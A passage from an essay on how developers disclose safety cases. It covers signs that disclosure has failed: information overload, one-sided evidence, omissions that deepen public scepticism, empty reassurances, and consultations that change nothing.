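Two replies to John's argument are stronger. First, the climate emails became public because someone took them, without any explanation from the scientists, so they are a poor guide to what happens when a developer publishes its own disagreements and explains why experts in the field often disagree. Second, if a developer may withhold whatever the public might misunderstand, outsiders cannot tell a harmless embarrassment from a serious flaw. John's argument is more persuasive for a scientist with nothing to gain than for a company seeking permission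 to build something. Still, it gives developers a good reason to explain how analysts normally work before showing readers the exceptions, and to use the two-question test to check that the explanation worked.

### Signs that disclosure has failed

Overload is probably the easiest failure to detect. Readers with the full document do no better on the two-question test than readers with a two-page summary, or they each name a different assumption. They may also take a long time to find the register or give up before reaching it. Adding another explanatory document will usually make the overload worse. The developer should instead move the few decisive judgements to the front.

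One-sided evidence is harder to notice because each sentence may be true. Readers can suspect it if every test, expert and comparison supports the conclusion, since real investigations nearly always produce some unfavourable results. In the two-question test, people may be able to name the main assumption but not any evidence against it.

Omissions can also alienate the people a developer most wants to reassure. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about vaccination. Roughly a third said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical. Nearly all of these people blamed messages they could not understand, and most thought important information was missing, including about harms and uncertainties. People aren't always right about what changed their minds, and those who already disliked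 the vaccines had a motive to blame the communication. But their complaints fit the finding that doubters trust balanced texts more.

A reassurance is empty if it would read the same whatever the analysts had found. "Safety is our highest priority" is an obvious example, but "we carried out extensive testing" and "some uncertainty remains" are nearly as empty. An editor can check a sentence by moving it into the safety case for a different system. If it still fits, it is too general. The editor can also ask readers what result would have made the developer write something else. If they have no idea, the sentence needs a number or a condition. In van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, a vague admission of uncertainty reduced trust more than a range did and gave people less information.

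The last failure is a consultation in which people find real weaknesses and the developer does not act on them. The usual sign is a long list of comments with the same polite reply to each, followed by a final version that matches the draft. A simple count of changes can mislead. If a developer receives 200 comments and makes 90 changes, of which 88 correct the wording and two alter an assumption, it would be fair to report the two kinds of change separately. A developer may have good reasons to reject a comment, but it should ask the commenter whether its reply answers the point.

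If none of the 200 comments led to a change in a scenario, an assumption or a result, the developer needs to know why. The commenters may have examined the important judgements and found them sound, or they may never have noticed them. Asking a sample of commenters the two questions would help show which.
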